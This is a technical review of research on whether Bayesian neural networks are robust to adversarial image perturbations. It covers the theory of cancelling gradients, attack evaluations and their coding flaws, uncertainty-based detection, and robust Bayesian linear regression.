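Mixing an accurate network with a robust one preserves some of the clean accuracy that a single robust network loses. A Bayesian neural network averages many more networks. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that none of these networks has to be robust, provided that their weaknesses cancel out in the average.

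Realistic images probably occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel grids. Training determines a network's outputs on this surface but leaves them largely free elsewhere, so an attacker can alter an image in whichever direction off the surface lowers the output fastest. If the outputs of the networks in a Bayesian average slope in opposite directions off the surface, the slopes cancel and the averaged output is flat there. Accuracy on unaltered images is unaffected.

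### How the gradients are supposed to cancel

Carbone and colleagues consider a very wide network that has learned from unlimited data and has zero loss everywhere on the surface where the data lie. The loss doesn't change along this surface, so any gradient must be at right angles to it. If the data filled the whole space around an input, the gradient there would be zero and a gradient attack couldn't start.

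They then show that each such network has a partner with the same outputs on the surface but the opposite gradient at the attacked input. They construct the partner by adding to the network's output a function that is zero on the surface and whose slope away from the surface reverses the gradient at that input. A wide enough network can represent the sum.

Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a prior that favours neither they are equally probable. Carbone and colleagues conclude that their gradients cancel:

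average over p(w|D) of ∇ₓ L(x, w) = 0

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because posterior probability belongs to regions of weight space, and the networks that slope one way could occupy a larger region than their partners that slope the other way. Bortolussi and colleagues, the same six researchers, acknowledge this in their later paper, which describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it for a narrower case.

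Stating the result in terms of the loss is also a problem. A differentiable loss that is never negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, because that is its minimum. This is true even of a single vulnerable network, so a zero loss gradient doesn't show robustness. The argument is informative only when applied to the gradient of the network's output, which the later proof uses.

### A two-feature example

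Suppose that a network computes

f(x) = x₁ + a · x₂

and predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero. The true output is x₁, and every training input has x₂ = 0, so the data say nothing about a.

A network with a = 5 outputs 0.3 for an input with x₁ = 0.3, but changing x₂ by −0.1 lowers the output to −0.2 and flips the label. The squared loss nevertheless has zero gradient at the original input. In the partner network, a = −5, and the same change raises the output to 0.8. The two outputs still average 0.3. If the posterior for a is symmetric around zero, the averaged output stays at 0.3 whatever the attacker does to x₂.

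A point-estimate model can get the same protection from weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Since a has no effect on the training loss, the penalty pulls it to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a typical decay of 0.0005, a would fall from 5 to below 3 after about 10,000 updates, and the change of −0.1 would no longer flip the label.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this holds for linear models in general. If a model is linear in its parameters, the posterior average usually makes the same prediction as the MAP estimate, the single most probable setting of the parameters. With a Gaussian prior, finding the MAP estimate amounts to training with weight decay.

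Without weight decay, the training data never change a, so it keeps its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that a similar thing happens in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They train only the hidden layer's weights. If the data lie on a flat surface, the slope at right angles to it is very probably at least

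√( kℓ / (2md) )

Here k of the m hidden units are active, and ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the surface. If k/m and ℓ/d are both one half, the slope is at least 0.35, however long training lasts.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee that a small change flips the label. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change does flip it, but only when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this allows at most eight hidden units. They also show that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large weights makes the network more robust to changes off the surface.

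Even where cancellation works, it isn't specific to Bayesian models. Averaging ordinary networks with different random starting weights would also help in this setting, because their slopes off the surface are equally likely to point either way.

### The proof for flat surfaces

Bortolussi and colleagues replace the pairing of individual networks with a calculation. A BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its kernel K(x, x′) describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. After training on inputs u₁, …, u_N, the average output is

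f̄(x) = c₁ · K(x, u₁) + … + c_N · K(x, u_N)

where the coefficients c depend on the training data but not on x.

For a fully connected network, K depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. Suppose the data surface is flat and passes through the origin, and let v be a direction perpendicular to it. As x moves off the surface along v, its dot product with a training input u changes at the rate v · u, which is zero. Its squared length changes at the rate 2v · x, which is also zero on the surface. No term in the sum changes to first order, so the average output has zero slope in every direction perpendicular to the surface.

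This result does not require unlimited data or zero loss. Bortolussi and colleagues extend it to classification, where it applies to the average of the score before it is converted to a probability.

For a flat surface, even infinite width is unnecessary. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if every first-layer weight has the same independent Gaussian prior, the data don't affect the off-surface part of these weights, so its posterior is the same as its prior, which is symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of the off-surface part therefore gives an equally probable network, which does on one side of the surface exactly what the original does on the other. The averaged output is then the same at equal distances on both sides, so its slope across the surface must be zero. The 2020 argument lacked this pairing of each network with another of the same posterior probability.

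In a small regression test by Bortolussi and colleagues, all the data lie on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.01 to 0.05 for BNNs sampled with HMC, compared with 0.12 for an ordinarily trained network. The exact average would be zero at any width under the priors the theorem assumes, so the remaining slope presumably comes from imperfect sampling.

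### From a zero slope to robust accuracy

A slope of zero at one point doesn't limit how much the output changes within the whole perturbation budget. Suppose the posterior contains only two equally probable networks,

f(x) = x₁ − 8 · max(0, a · x₂), with a = 1 or a = −1

Both networks fit the data at x₂ = 0. If the kink there is slightly rounded, their slopes with respect to x₂ are −4 and 4, which cancel in the average. But if x₁ is 0.3 and the attacker moves x₂ by 0.1 in either direction, one network's output falls to −0.5 while the other's stays at 0.3. The average falls from 0.3 to −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

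Something similar can happen in real BNNs. Izmailov and colleagues show that when the data lie on a flat surface, the averaged prediction of a ReLU network generally depends on how far the input is from that surface. The average is insensitive to small off-surface changes only when the input is on the surface. The MAP prediction is completely insensitive to off-surface changes, because the MAP estimate sets all the off-surface weights to zero.

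The corner pixels of MNIST are always black in the training images, so the data don't constrain the weights on them. Weight decay shrinks these weights to about zero in the MAP estimate, but they are random in each network drawn from the posterior. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the MAP network remained very accurate and the BNN did not. This result shows that averaging over unconstrained weights can do harm that weight decay avoids, but it doesn't show that BNNs are worse under attack, because such noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

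Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the inputs hardly vary. This prior in effect brings the BNN closer to the MAP estimate for inputs off the surface. It made BNNs more accurate on corrupted images, especially noisy ones.

The theorem covers only attacks at right angles to the surface, so attacks along it can still succeed. In the two-feature example, an input with x₁ = 0.05 changes class if the attacker subtracts 0.1 from x₁, and averaging over *a* doesn't prevent this. In the regression test, the BNNs' slope along the line averaged at least 1.2, because they had to follow the true function.

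The distributions with a proven trade-off do not contradict the theorem, because their attacks also stay where data occur. In the alternating stripes of Zhang and colleagues, the most accurate classifier has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, but the classifier's robust accuracy is also zero. Bortolussi and colleagues claim robustness only to gradient-based attacks, which this example shows is much weaker than high robust accuracy.

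The choice of loss matters too. Both papers define the worst perturbation as the one that most increases the average of the networks' losses, which isn't the same as the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose that a has a posterior standard deviation of 5 in the two-feature example. If the attacker changes x₁ by δ₁ and x₂ by δ₂, the average squared loss is

δ₁² + 25 · δ₂²

An ℓ2-bounded attacker who maximizes this loss perturbs only x₂, which has no effect on the averaged prediction. Perturbing x₁ instead might have changed the label, so a failed attack of this kind is weak evidence about the BNN's robust accuracy.

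### Curved surfaces and a limited number of networks

The proof requires the training inputs to lie on a flat surface, because they must all be at right angles to the same off-surface direction. Image datasets lie only roughly on such a surface. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The other directions still contain some variation, which a classifier may use.

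On a curved surface, moving away from one class's data can mean moving towards another's. If one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a concentric circle of radius 1.3, moving straight outward from the inner circle leads to the outer one. An accurate classifier has to change its answer along the way, and its output has no reason to be flat at the start. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby training inputs influence a prediction, and a small piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat. They do not prove this, but it is plausible when the surface bends slowly and other classes are far away.

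The theorem also concerns the exact posterior average, while a real BNN averages a limited number of draws. Suppose there are 400 off-surface features instead of one, each with its own coefficient like a, and each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 5. In an average of 100 networks, a typical coefficient is still about 0.5 in size. If an attacker changes all 400 features together, the slope is about 0.5 × √400 = 10, so an ℓ2 change of 0.1 lowers the output by about 1. This is a tenth of the effect on a single network, but still more than enough to flip an output of 0.3. Preventing that flip would take more than 1,100 draws.

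Variational inference (VI) samples from an approximation to the posterior, so the average may not approach the true posterior average as the number of draws grows. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to VI.

### Gal and Smith's conditions

An earlier proof, which doesn't depend on gradients, gives two conditions that together guarantee a model has no adversarial examples (Gal and Smith, 2018, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*). The first is that the model classifies the training data with complete certainty and gives the same answer after any transformation that preserves the true labels, such as shifting a digit slightly. The second is that it becomes uncertain quickly enough away from the training inputs and their transformed copies.

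They measure this uncertainty by how much one would learn about the weights from the input's label. It is high when the networks in the posterior are individually confident but disagree, and it cannot exceed the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

The proof uses the fact that the model's output is continuous. Each training input and each transformed copy is therefore surrounded by a ball in which the model still gives the right class a probability above, say, 90%. Outside all these balls, the second condition keeps the probability of either class between 10% and 90%, so every prediction made with more than 90% confidence is correct.

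Gal and Smith's result is weaker than it sounds because their definition of an adversarial example requires a confident prediction. If an attack lowers the right class's probability from 95% to 40% in a two-class problem, the model gives the wrong label with only 60% confidence. This is a robust error, but not an adversarial example by their definition. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls, so the model could be correct only for tiny perturbations.

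The condition about transformations is very demanding. For two concentric spheres, Gal and Smith show that a model unaffected by rotation needs only one training example from each sphere, because rotating that example produces every other point on its sphere. For photographs, however, nobody has a list of all the transformations that turn one picture of a cat into another, and building a model unaffected by all of them would mean solving most of the classification problem. Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice.

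Without the right invariances, a model can still avoid confident mistakes by being uncertain about everything except its training inputs. Gal and Smith recognize that such a model would be of little use, and they do not claim that any real BNN meets both conditions. They found that Monte Carlo dropout left "holes" far from the training data where the model was wrongly confident, while HMC did not.

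Their proof isn't specific to Bayesian models either. They note that a nearest-neighbour classifier can meet the conditions if its distance measure ignores the irrelevant transformations and it declines to answer when the nearest example is too far away.

### Averaging networks or drawing one at random

A classifier could draw a single network at random from the posterior for each prediction, instead of averaging the networks. The vanishing-gradient theorem doesn't guarantee that such a classifier is robust. Suppose again that a is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, x₁ is 0.3, and the attacker changes x₂ by −0.1. The average output is still 0.3, but a randomly drawn network gives the wrong label whenever a is above 3, which happens 27% of the time. If the attacker can see which network was drawn before choosing the direction of the change, the error rate rises to 55%.

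However, averaging networks isn't always more robust than drawing one at random. Suppose three equally confident networks all classify an unperturbed input correctly. If each perturbation fools only one of them, a majority vote is always right under attack, while a randomly drawn network is right two thirds of the time. If each perturbation fools two of them, the vote is always wrong under attack, but a randomly drawn network is right one third of the time.

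In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study this kind of randomness as a game between attacker and defender. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. But their game penalizes the attacker for changing inputs. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco-Heredia, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2023) prove that without that penalty, when there are two classes, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust.

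A threshold argument shows this. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn network answers "positive" at x, and suppose the attacker knows h but not which network will be drawn. For a truly positive input, the attacker picks the allowed perturbation that gives h its lowest value, m. The drawn network is then right with probability m. A deterministic rule that answers "positive" whenever h(x) is above a threshold t is right under every allowed perturbation of this input if t is below m. If t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this also happens with probability m.

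The same reasoning works for negative inputs. The randomized classifier's robust accuracy is therefore the average robust accuracy of the threshold rules, and at least one rule must do as well as the average. The same is true of clean accuracy and of any weighted sum of the two. So with two classes, a randomized classifier can't have a higher weighted sum than the best deterministic classifier, and randomizing can't remove a trade-off that applies to all deterministic classifiers.

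The best threshold need not be one half, so this result doesn't favour the majority vote or the posterior predictive mean. The better rule may also lie outside the family of trainable networks. Within such a family, averaging networks or drawing one at random could still improve on the best single network.

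## Attack tests of ordinarily trained Bayesian neural networks

The theorem about vanishing gradients applies to infinitely wide networks, exact posteriors and data on a flat surface. Trained BNNs meet these conditions only roughly, so researchers have to test their robustness by attacking them.

The first results were very favourable. Carbone and colleagues used HMC and VI to fit BNNs to the unaltered images of MNIST and FashionMNIST, then averaged the gradient of the loss over more and more networks drawn from the posterior. Single networks had large gradients, but the average shrank and settled near zero by about 100 draws, faster under HMC than under VI. The theory predicts this, but averaging 100 vectors that point in unrelated directions also gives a vector only about a tenth as long as one of them. Carbone and colleagues note that a small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, because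 FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

They therefore attacked 500 images with a budget of 0.1. For comparison, they tried a random attack, which randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 at each pixel. The table gives the share of images that each BNN still classified correctly.

| Dataset and method | Random attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
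| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than FGSM or PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients make the two attacks ineffective. That is probably right, since a search for the worst perturbation that does less damage than random changes is a classic symptom of gradient masking. The random changes are also within the attack budget, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST is at most about 85%, not 97%.

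### Accuracy and stability across a thousand networks

Bortolussi and colleagues also report the main evidence against a trade-off in BNNs, a comparison of more than a thousand networks. They varied the number of layers, width and other settings, and fitted the networks with HMC, VI or ordinary training. For each network they plotted clean accuracy against stability under FGSM.

Among the accurate point-estimate networks, higher accuracy came with lower stability, whereas under HMC the two rose together. Wider networks were also more stable, which fits a theorem about infinitely wide networks. The pattern was much less clear under VI, where accuracy and stability seemed to be negatively correlated, though less strongly than under ordinary training. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest this is because VI's posteriors are too narrow.

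They chose a different ε for each of the three methods, based on the method's average robustness. The plots can therefore show whether accuracy and stability rise together within a method, but not which method is more stable. The HMC sampler's settings also varied, from 10 steps of size 0.0001 per draw to 20 steps of size 0.025, so some runs moved 500 times as far as others between draws. The least accurate HMC networks may simply be the ones whose sampler hardly left its starting point.

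A smaller test by Bortolussi and colleagues uses the same budget for all three methods, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. It compares networks with one hidden layer of 512 units by counting the images on which the attack fails.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM fails | PGD fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
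| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

Even at face value, these figures show a trade-off between the methods, since those with higher clean accuracy are less robust on both datasets. On MNIST, HMC lost seven points of clean accuracy, whereas TRADES lost 0.02 points with three times the budget.

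### Tests with other attacks and other averages

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, because networks that resist gradient attacks might still be vulnerable to others. ZOO changes pixels slightly and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the model's output. It was less effective against BNNs than against point-estimate networks, and least effective against BNNs trained with HMC.

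This is weaker support than it seems. The budgets again differed between the methods, and ZOO works only if small changes to the input change the output. If a network is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, small changes to the input leave the output the same, so the estimated gradient is zero too.

*Additional theory background and proofs*, the supplement to the 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues, tests whether averaging any set of networks is enough for robustness. It compares a BNN with a deep ensemble, which averages ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights. On MNIST, the ensemble of 100 networks had 99.4% clean accuracy but 0.3% accuracy under PGD. A single ordinary network had 97.69% clean accuracy and 1.45% under PGD, and a BNN fitted with VI had 96.1% and 89.8%.

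The result for the ensemble is convincing, because a successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable even if the attack is crude. It also suggests that averaging over random starting weights does little to protect against attacks on real images, although it would help in the idealized setting where the slopes off the data surface cancel. The BNN's large lead is less certain, because it depends on an attack that failed.

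Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid depending on one attack against the averaged prediction. They draw a network from the posterior and use a verification program for ordinary networks to check whether any allowed change to the input shifts the class probabilities by more than a threshold δ. Repeating this gives an estimate of p, the share of posterior networks that can shift that far. To get within θ of the true share, except with probability γ, they need at most about

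(1 / 2θ²) · ln(2/γ)

draws. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 draws, and a sequential test lets them stop earlier when p is close to 0 or 1. They used the method to compare HMC, VI and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and on a two-class set of German traffic signs.

This measures the stability of individual networks, but it also limits how far the BNN's averaged prediction can move. The unstable networks can shift each probability by at most 1 and the others by at most δ, so the average shifts by at most

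(1 − p) · δ + p

With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.145. We can conclude much less from a large p, because the networks' average may be stable even when every individual network is unstable, as in the theory of cancelling gradients.

### Three faults in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the favourable results and found three faults, each of which weakens an attack.

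The first is that the code averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses, as in the theory, instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose three networks classify an input into one of two classes and give the right class probabilities of 1%, 90% and 90%. The average is 60%, so the BNN is still right, and the attacker needs to change the predictions of the second and third networks. But the loss is steepest for the network that is most wrong, so the averaged gradient puts about ten times as much weight on shifting the first network's scores as on shifting either of the others'. The correct gradient puts about nine times as much weight on each of the other two as on the first.

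The second fault is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in ordinary networks. A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. These BNNs produce very large logits, and if one logit is 200 larger than the other, the class with the smaller logit gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero along with the gradient. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching for perturbations, then tested the perturbed images on the unmodified network.

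The third is that the code applied the softmax function twice. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through a softmax, but standard attack software takes logits as input and applies another. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% certainty into one of only 23%. The cross-entropy loss normally rises without limit as the right class becomes less probable, but after the second softmax it stays between 1.46 and 2.46, so the loss surface that the attack climbs is much flatter.

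After correcting the faults, Feng and colleagues attacked BNNs from this work again on MNIST, using PGD with 40 steps.

| Method | Reported under FGSM / PGD | Corrected clean accuracy | Corrected under FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% / 97.0% | 95.89% | 11.62% / 2.19% |
| VI | 93.6% / 93.8% | 97.35% | 51.45% / 0.07% |

The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% reflects a larger attack budget as well as the corrections. Carbone and colleagues reported their figures for a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues describe the corrected attack with a budget of 0.3, which is customary for MNIST. The new results show that these BNNs have almost no robustness at 0.3. Feng and colleagues don't give a corrected figure for 0.1, so it is still unclear how robust the networks are at that budget.

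Feng and colleagues found similar problems in a 2021 method by Jiaru Zhang and others, which adds a penalty during training to make BNNs more robust. The attack in the method's code used a single randomly drawn network, and its PGD step was at least tens of thousands of times larger than the budget. A step that large moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the allowed range, so PGD can't refine its search. At a budget of 0.16, where the method's reported benefit was largest, correcting these problems lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22%.

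Simple checks would have exposed these faults. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradients during an attack and raising the budget until the model fails. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, a deterministic model can then classify only 10% of the images correctly. If its measured accuracy stays well above that, the attack isn't working.

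### BNNs and ordinary networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs and compared them with point-estimate networks of the same architecture. They tested HMC, VI, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space VI, a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. PGD took 40 steps and averaged ten posterior draws at each step, and the final predictions averaged 100 draws. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

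| Method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| VI | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space VI | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Function-space VI appears to be 20 points more robust than the point-estimate network under FGSM, but the difference almost disappears under PGD. BNNs don't consistently do better under FGSM. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy under FGSM was 37.18% for the point-estimate version, 21.44% for HMC and 2.60% for VI. All three had about 1% or less under PGD. On FashionMNIST, accuracy under PGD was 6.73% for HMC and 8.02% for the point-estimate network.

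These tests are strong evidence that ordinary Bayesian inference doesn't make a network robust at the usual budgets. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps a little, because models that all fail at a large budget may still differ at a smaller one. Feng and colleagues tried a range of smaller budgets while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and training length, and found no marked advantage for BNNs. However, robust accuracy at small budgets varied substantially with the random seed and training settings, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

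Feng and colleagues cite other work with similar findings. In 2021, Blaas compared an HMC network with a point-estimate network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness. Blaas and Roberts found a trade-off in BNNs fitted with VI. Narrow priors kept the weights small and the network smooth, which made it more robust but less able to fit the data. Wide priors had the opposite effect.

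None of these results contradicts the limit theorem. Feng and colleagues say they don't dispute it, and doubt only that it explains the behaviour of finite networks. Neither group came close to sampling the exact posterior that the theorem requires. Feng and colleagues describe an HMC sampler that took 20 steps per draw on 10,000 MNIST images, and Carbone and colleagues used 10 steps per draw for their gradient measurements, far fewer than Izmailov and colleagues needed. Feng and colleagues may also have used different sampler settings for their main results, because they say the settings they describe give about 96% clean accuracy, but they list 99.26% in those results.

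Feng and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison of a thousand networks, so they neither confirmed nor directly refuted the positive correlation between accuracy and stability under HMC. The faults in the attack might explain this correlation. When a gradient rounds to zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the BNN appears perfectly stable. More accurate networks are often more confident, so their gradients would round to zero more often. Repeating the comparison with a corrected attack and the same budget for all networks would test this explanation.

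The early 2024 version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues keeps the original conclusions and contains no reply to the criticism, which appeared the same year. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) still describes the vulnerability of Bayesian models as a matter of foundational debate, though it cites Feng and colleagues as showing that Bayesian methods don't guarantee robustness.

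### Using uncertainty to reject attacked images

A BNN that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if it knew when to decline to answer. It can measure its uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. This splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the networks' predictions + model uncertainty

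Gal and Smith used model uncertainty in their proof. It measures disagreement between networks, so it accounts for all the uncertainty when two networks are each certain of different answers, and none of it when both give 50:50. Attacked images should cause disagreement if they lie off the data surface.

In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that model uncertainty helped a dropout network detect attacked pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in the test's code. When adding noise to some of the comparison pictures, the code cut off pixel values outside 0 to 1, although the images used a scale of 0 to 255. These pictures came out nearly identical, so the network was confident about them, which made it seem uncertain about the attacked pictures by comparison. The code also left the network's normalization layers in training mode, which could reveal which group of pictures it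 was processing. After these errors were corrected, detection was no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues then tested detection with their own BNNs. Half of the test images were clean and half attacked, and the BNN rejected the most uncertain ones first. They measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives about 50%. If the BNN gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, perfect detection gives about 85% and the worst possible detection about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line as the BNN rejects more images. It actually follows a curve, because the number of remaining images shrinks.)

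Their strongest attack, PGD+, spends 40 steps making the BNN misclassify the image and another 40 making it certain of its answer.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| VI | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space VI | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

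Except for HMC on MNIST, every method did worse than random rejection, so the BNNs were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Plain PGD was enough to cause this even though it ignores uncertainty, probably because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes the networks agree on the wrong class. FGSM takes only one step and was much easier to detect, with scores between 62% and 89%, so detecting it is poor evidence that a detector works.

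Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but HMC on MNIST still did better than random rejection, so its uncertainty evidently contained some information about which images were attacked. A stronger attack might remove this advantage. PGD+ is not always the strongest attack, since dropout on MNIST did slightly worse under plain PGD.

An attacker can also make a BNN accept images that don't belong to any of its classes. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with house numbers from SVHN and altered the house numbers so that the BNN became certain about them. All three methods tested on CIFAR-10 rejected nearly all of the genuine CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers, so they scored about 15%, the worst possible result.

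A 2022 result by Tramèr gives a general reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. A detector that works against every perturbation up to ε can in principle be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations up to ε/2. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If the detector accepts clean images, there is always one to find, because the original is within that distance. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. The search would take far too much computation to be practical, but it follows that a very good detector would be almost as remarkable as a very robust classifier.

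Arce and colleagues make attacks on uncertainty more systematic. Their method works for any quantity that is an average over the BNN's predictions, including an expected value or a measure of uncertainty. If μ(x′) is that quantity for the altered input x′ and G is the attacker's target, the attack minimizes

(μ(x′) − G)²

within the perturbation budget. Its gradient is 2(μ(x′) − G) · ∇μ(x′), a product of two averages, so they estimate each factor from a separate set of posterior draws to avoid bias. A second attack pushes the whole predictive distribution towards one that the attacker chooses. Both need only draws from the model's predictions and the associated gradients, so they also work when HMC or VI merely approximates the posterior. Arce and colleagues report that the attacks on predictive uncertainty were particularly effective.

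## Bayesian models trained against adversarial inputs

An ordinary posterior favours weights that fit the unaltered training data, whether or not they withstand an attack. Several groups have therefore combined Bayesian inference with adversarial training by computing a "robust posterior" from the loss under the worst perturbation of each input. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear regression, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

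### The robust posterior in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as θᵀx, a weighted sum of the features. An attacker who may change x by an ℓ2 distance of δ does the most damage by moving it along θ, which shifts the prediction by δ‖θ‖. The attacker picks whichever direction makes the error larger, so the squared error becomes

(|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖)²

If the prediction is off by 0.5, δ is 0.1 and ‖θ‖ is 2, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The robust posterior uses this loss in place of the ordinary one:

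q(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp( −(1/2σ²) · sum over the training data of (|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖)² )

where σ² is the noise variance. Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary posterior.

Writing r for y − θᵀx and multiplying out the loss gives

r² + 2δ‖θ‖·|r| + δ²‖θ‖²

The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a point-estimate method that adds a multiple of ‖θ‖² to the squared error to keep the weights small. Sabanayagam and colleagues show that the whole expression lies between r² + δ²‖θ‖² and twice that. The robust posterior therefore works largely by shrinking the weights, which doesn't require a Bayesian model.

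With unlimited data, both posteriors narrow to a single set of weights, and the trade-off is the same as for a point estimate. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the true weights have length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and δ = 0.5. The ordinary posterior converges to the true weights, which have a clean squared error of 0.25 and a worst-case error of 0.90. The robust posterior converges to weights that are 27% shorter, with a clean error of 0.32 and a worst-case error of 0.79. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.37 · ‖θ‖² per example gives the same weights.

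For δ = 0.1, the robust weights are only 4% shorter, and the clean error rises by less than 1%. A small drop in clean accuracy at this budget is therefore not evidence of a Bayesian advantage.

### Seven datasets and the effect of the prior

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two posteriors on seven regression datasets with δ = 0.1, after scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can therefore move one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation, or several features by less. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. Their size implies a noise variance of 1, in which case each score is half the squared error plus 0.919.

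The table gives clean and worst-case scores. The first two score columns use a prior variance of 1/d for each weight, where d is the number of features (between 5 and 11). The last column shows the ordinary posterior with a much narrower prior.

| Dataset | Ordinary, variance 1/d | Robust, variance 1/d | Ordinary, variance 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.1586 / 1.2539 | 1.1729 / 1.2178 | 1.1664 / 1.2221 |
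| Air Foil | 1.1656 / 1.2194 | 1.1690 / 1.2175 | 1.1714 / 1.2183 |
| Air Quality | 0.9665 / 0.9826 | 0.9670 / 0.9792 | 0.9668 / 0.9800 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0231 / 1.0552 | 1.0228 / 1.0469 | 1.0295 / 1.0471 |
| California Housing | 1.1193 / 1.1910 | 1.1267 / 1.1769 | 1.1195 / 1.1862 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.9709 / 0.9996 | 0.9731 / 0.9945 | 0.9834 / 1.0007 |
| Wine Quality | 1.2339 / 1.2696 | 1.2322 / 1.2627 | 1.2323 / 1.2642 |

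With a prior variance of 1/d, the robust posterior has a better worst-case score on all seven datasets. Its clean score is worse on five and better on two, but both improvements are well under one standard deviation. The biggest changes are on Abalone, where the clean squared error rises by about 6% and the worst-case error falls by about 11%.

Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that Bayesian models may not always show the severe trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in non-Bayesian ones. But they ran no point-estimate model on these datasets, so the experiment can't be used to compare the two.

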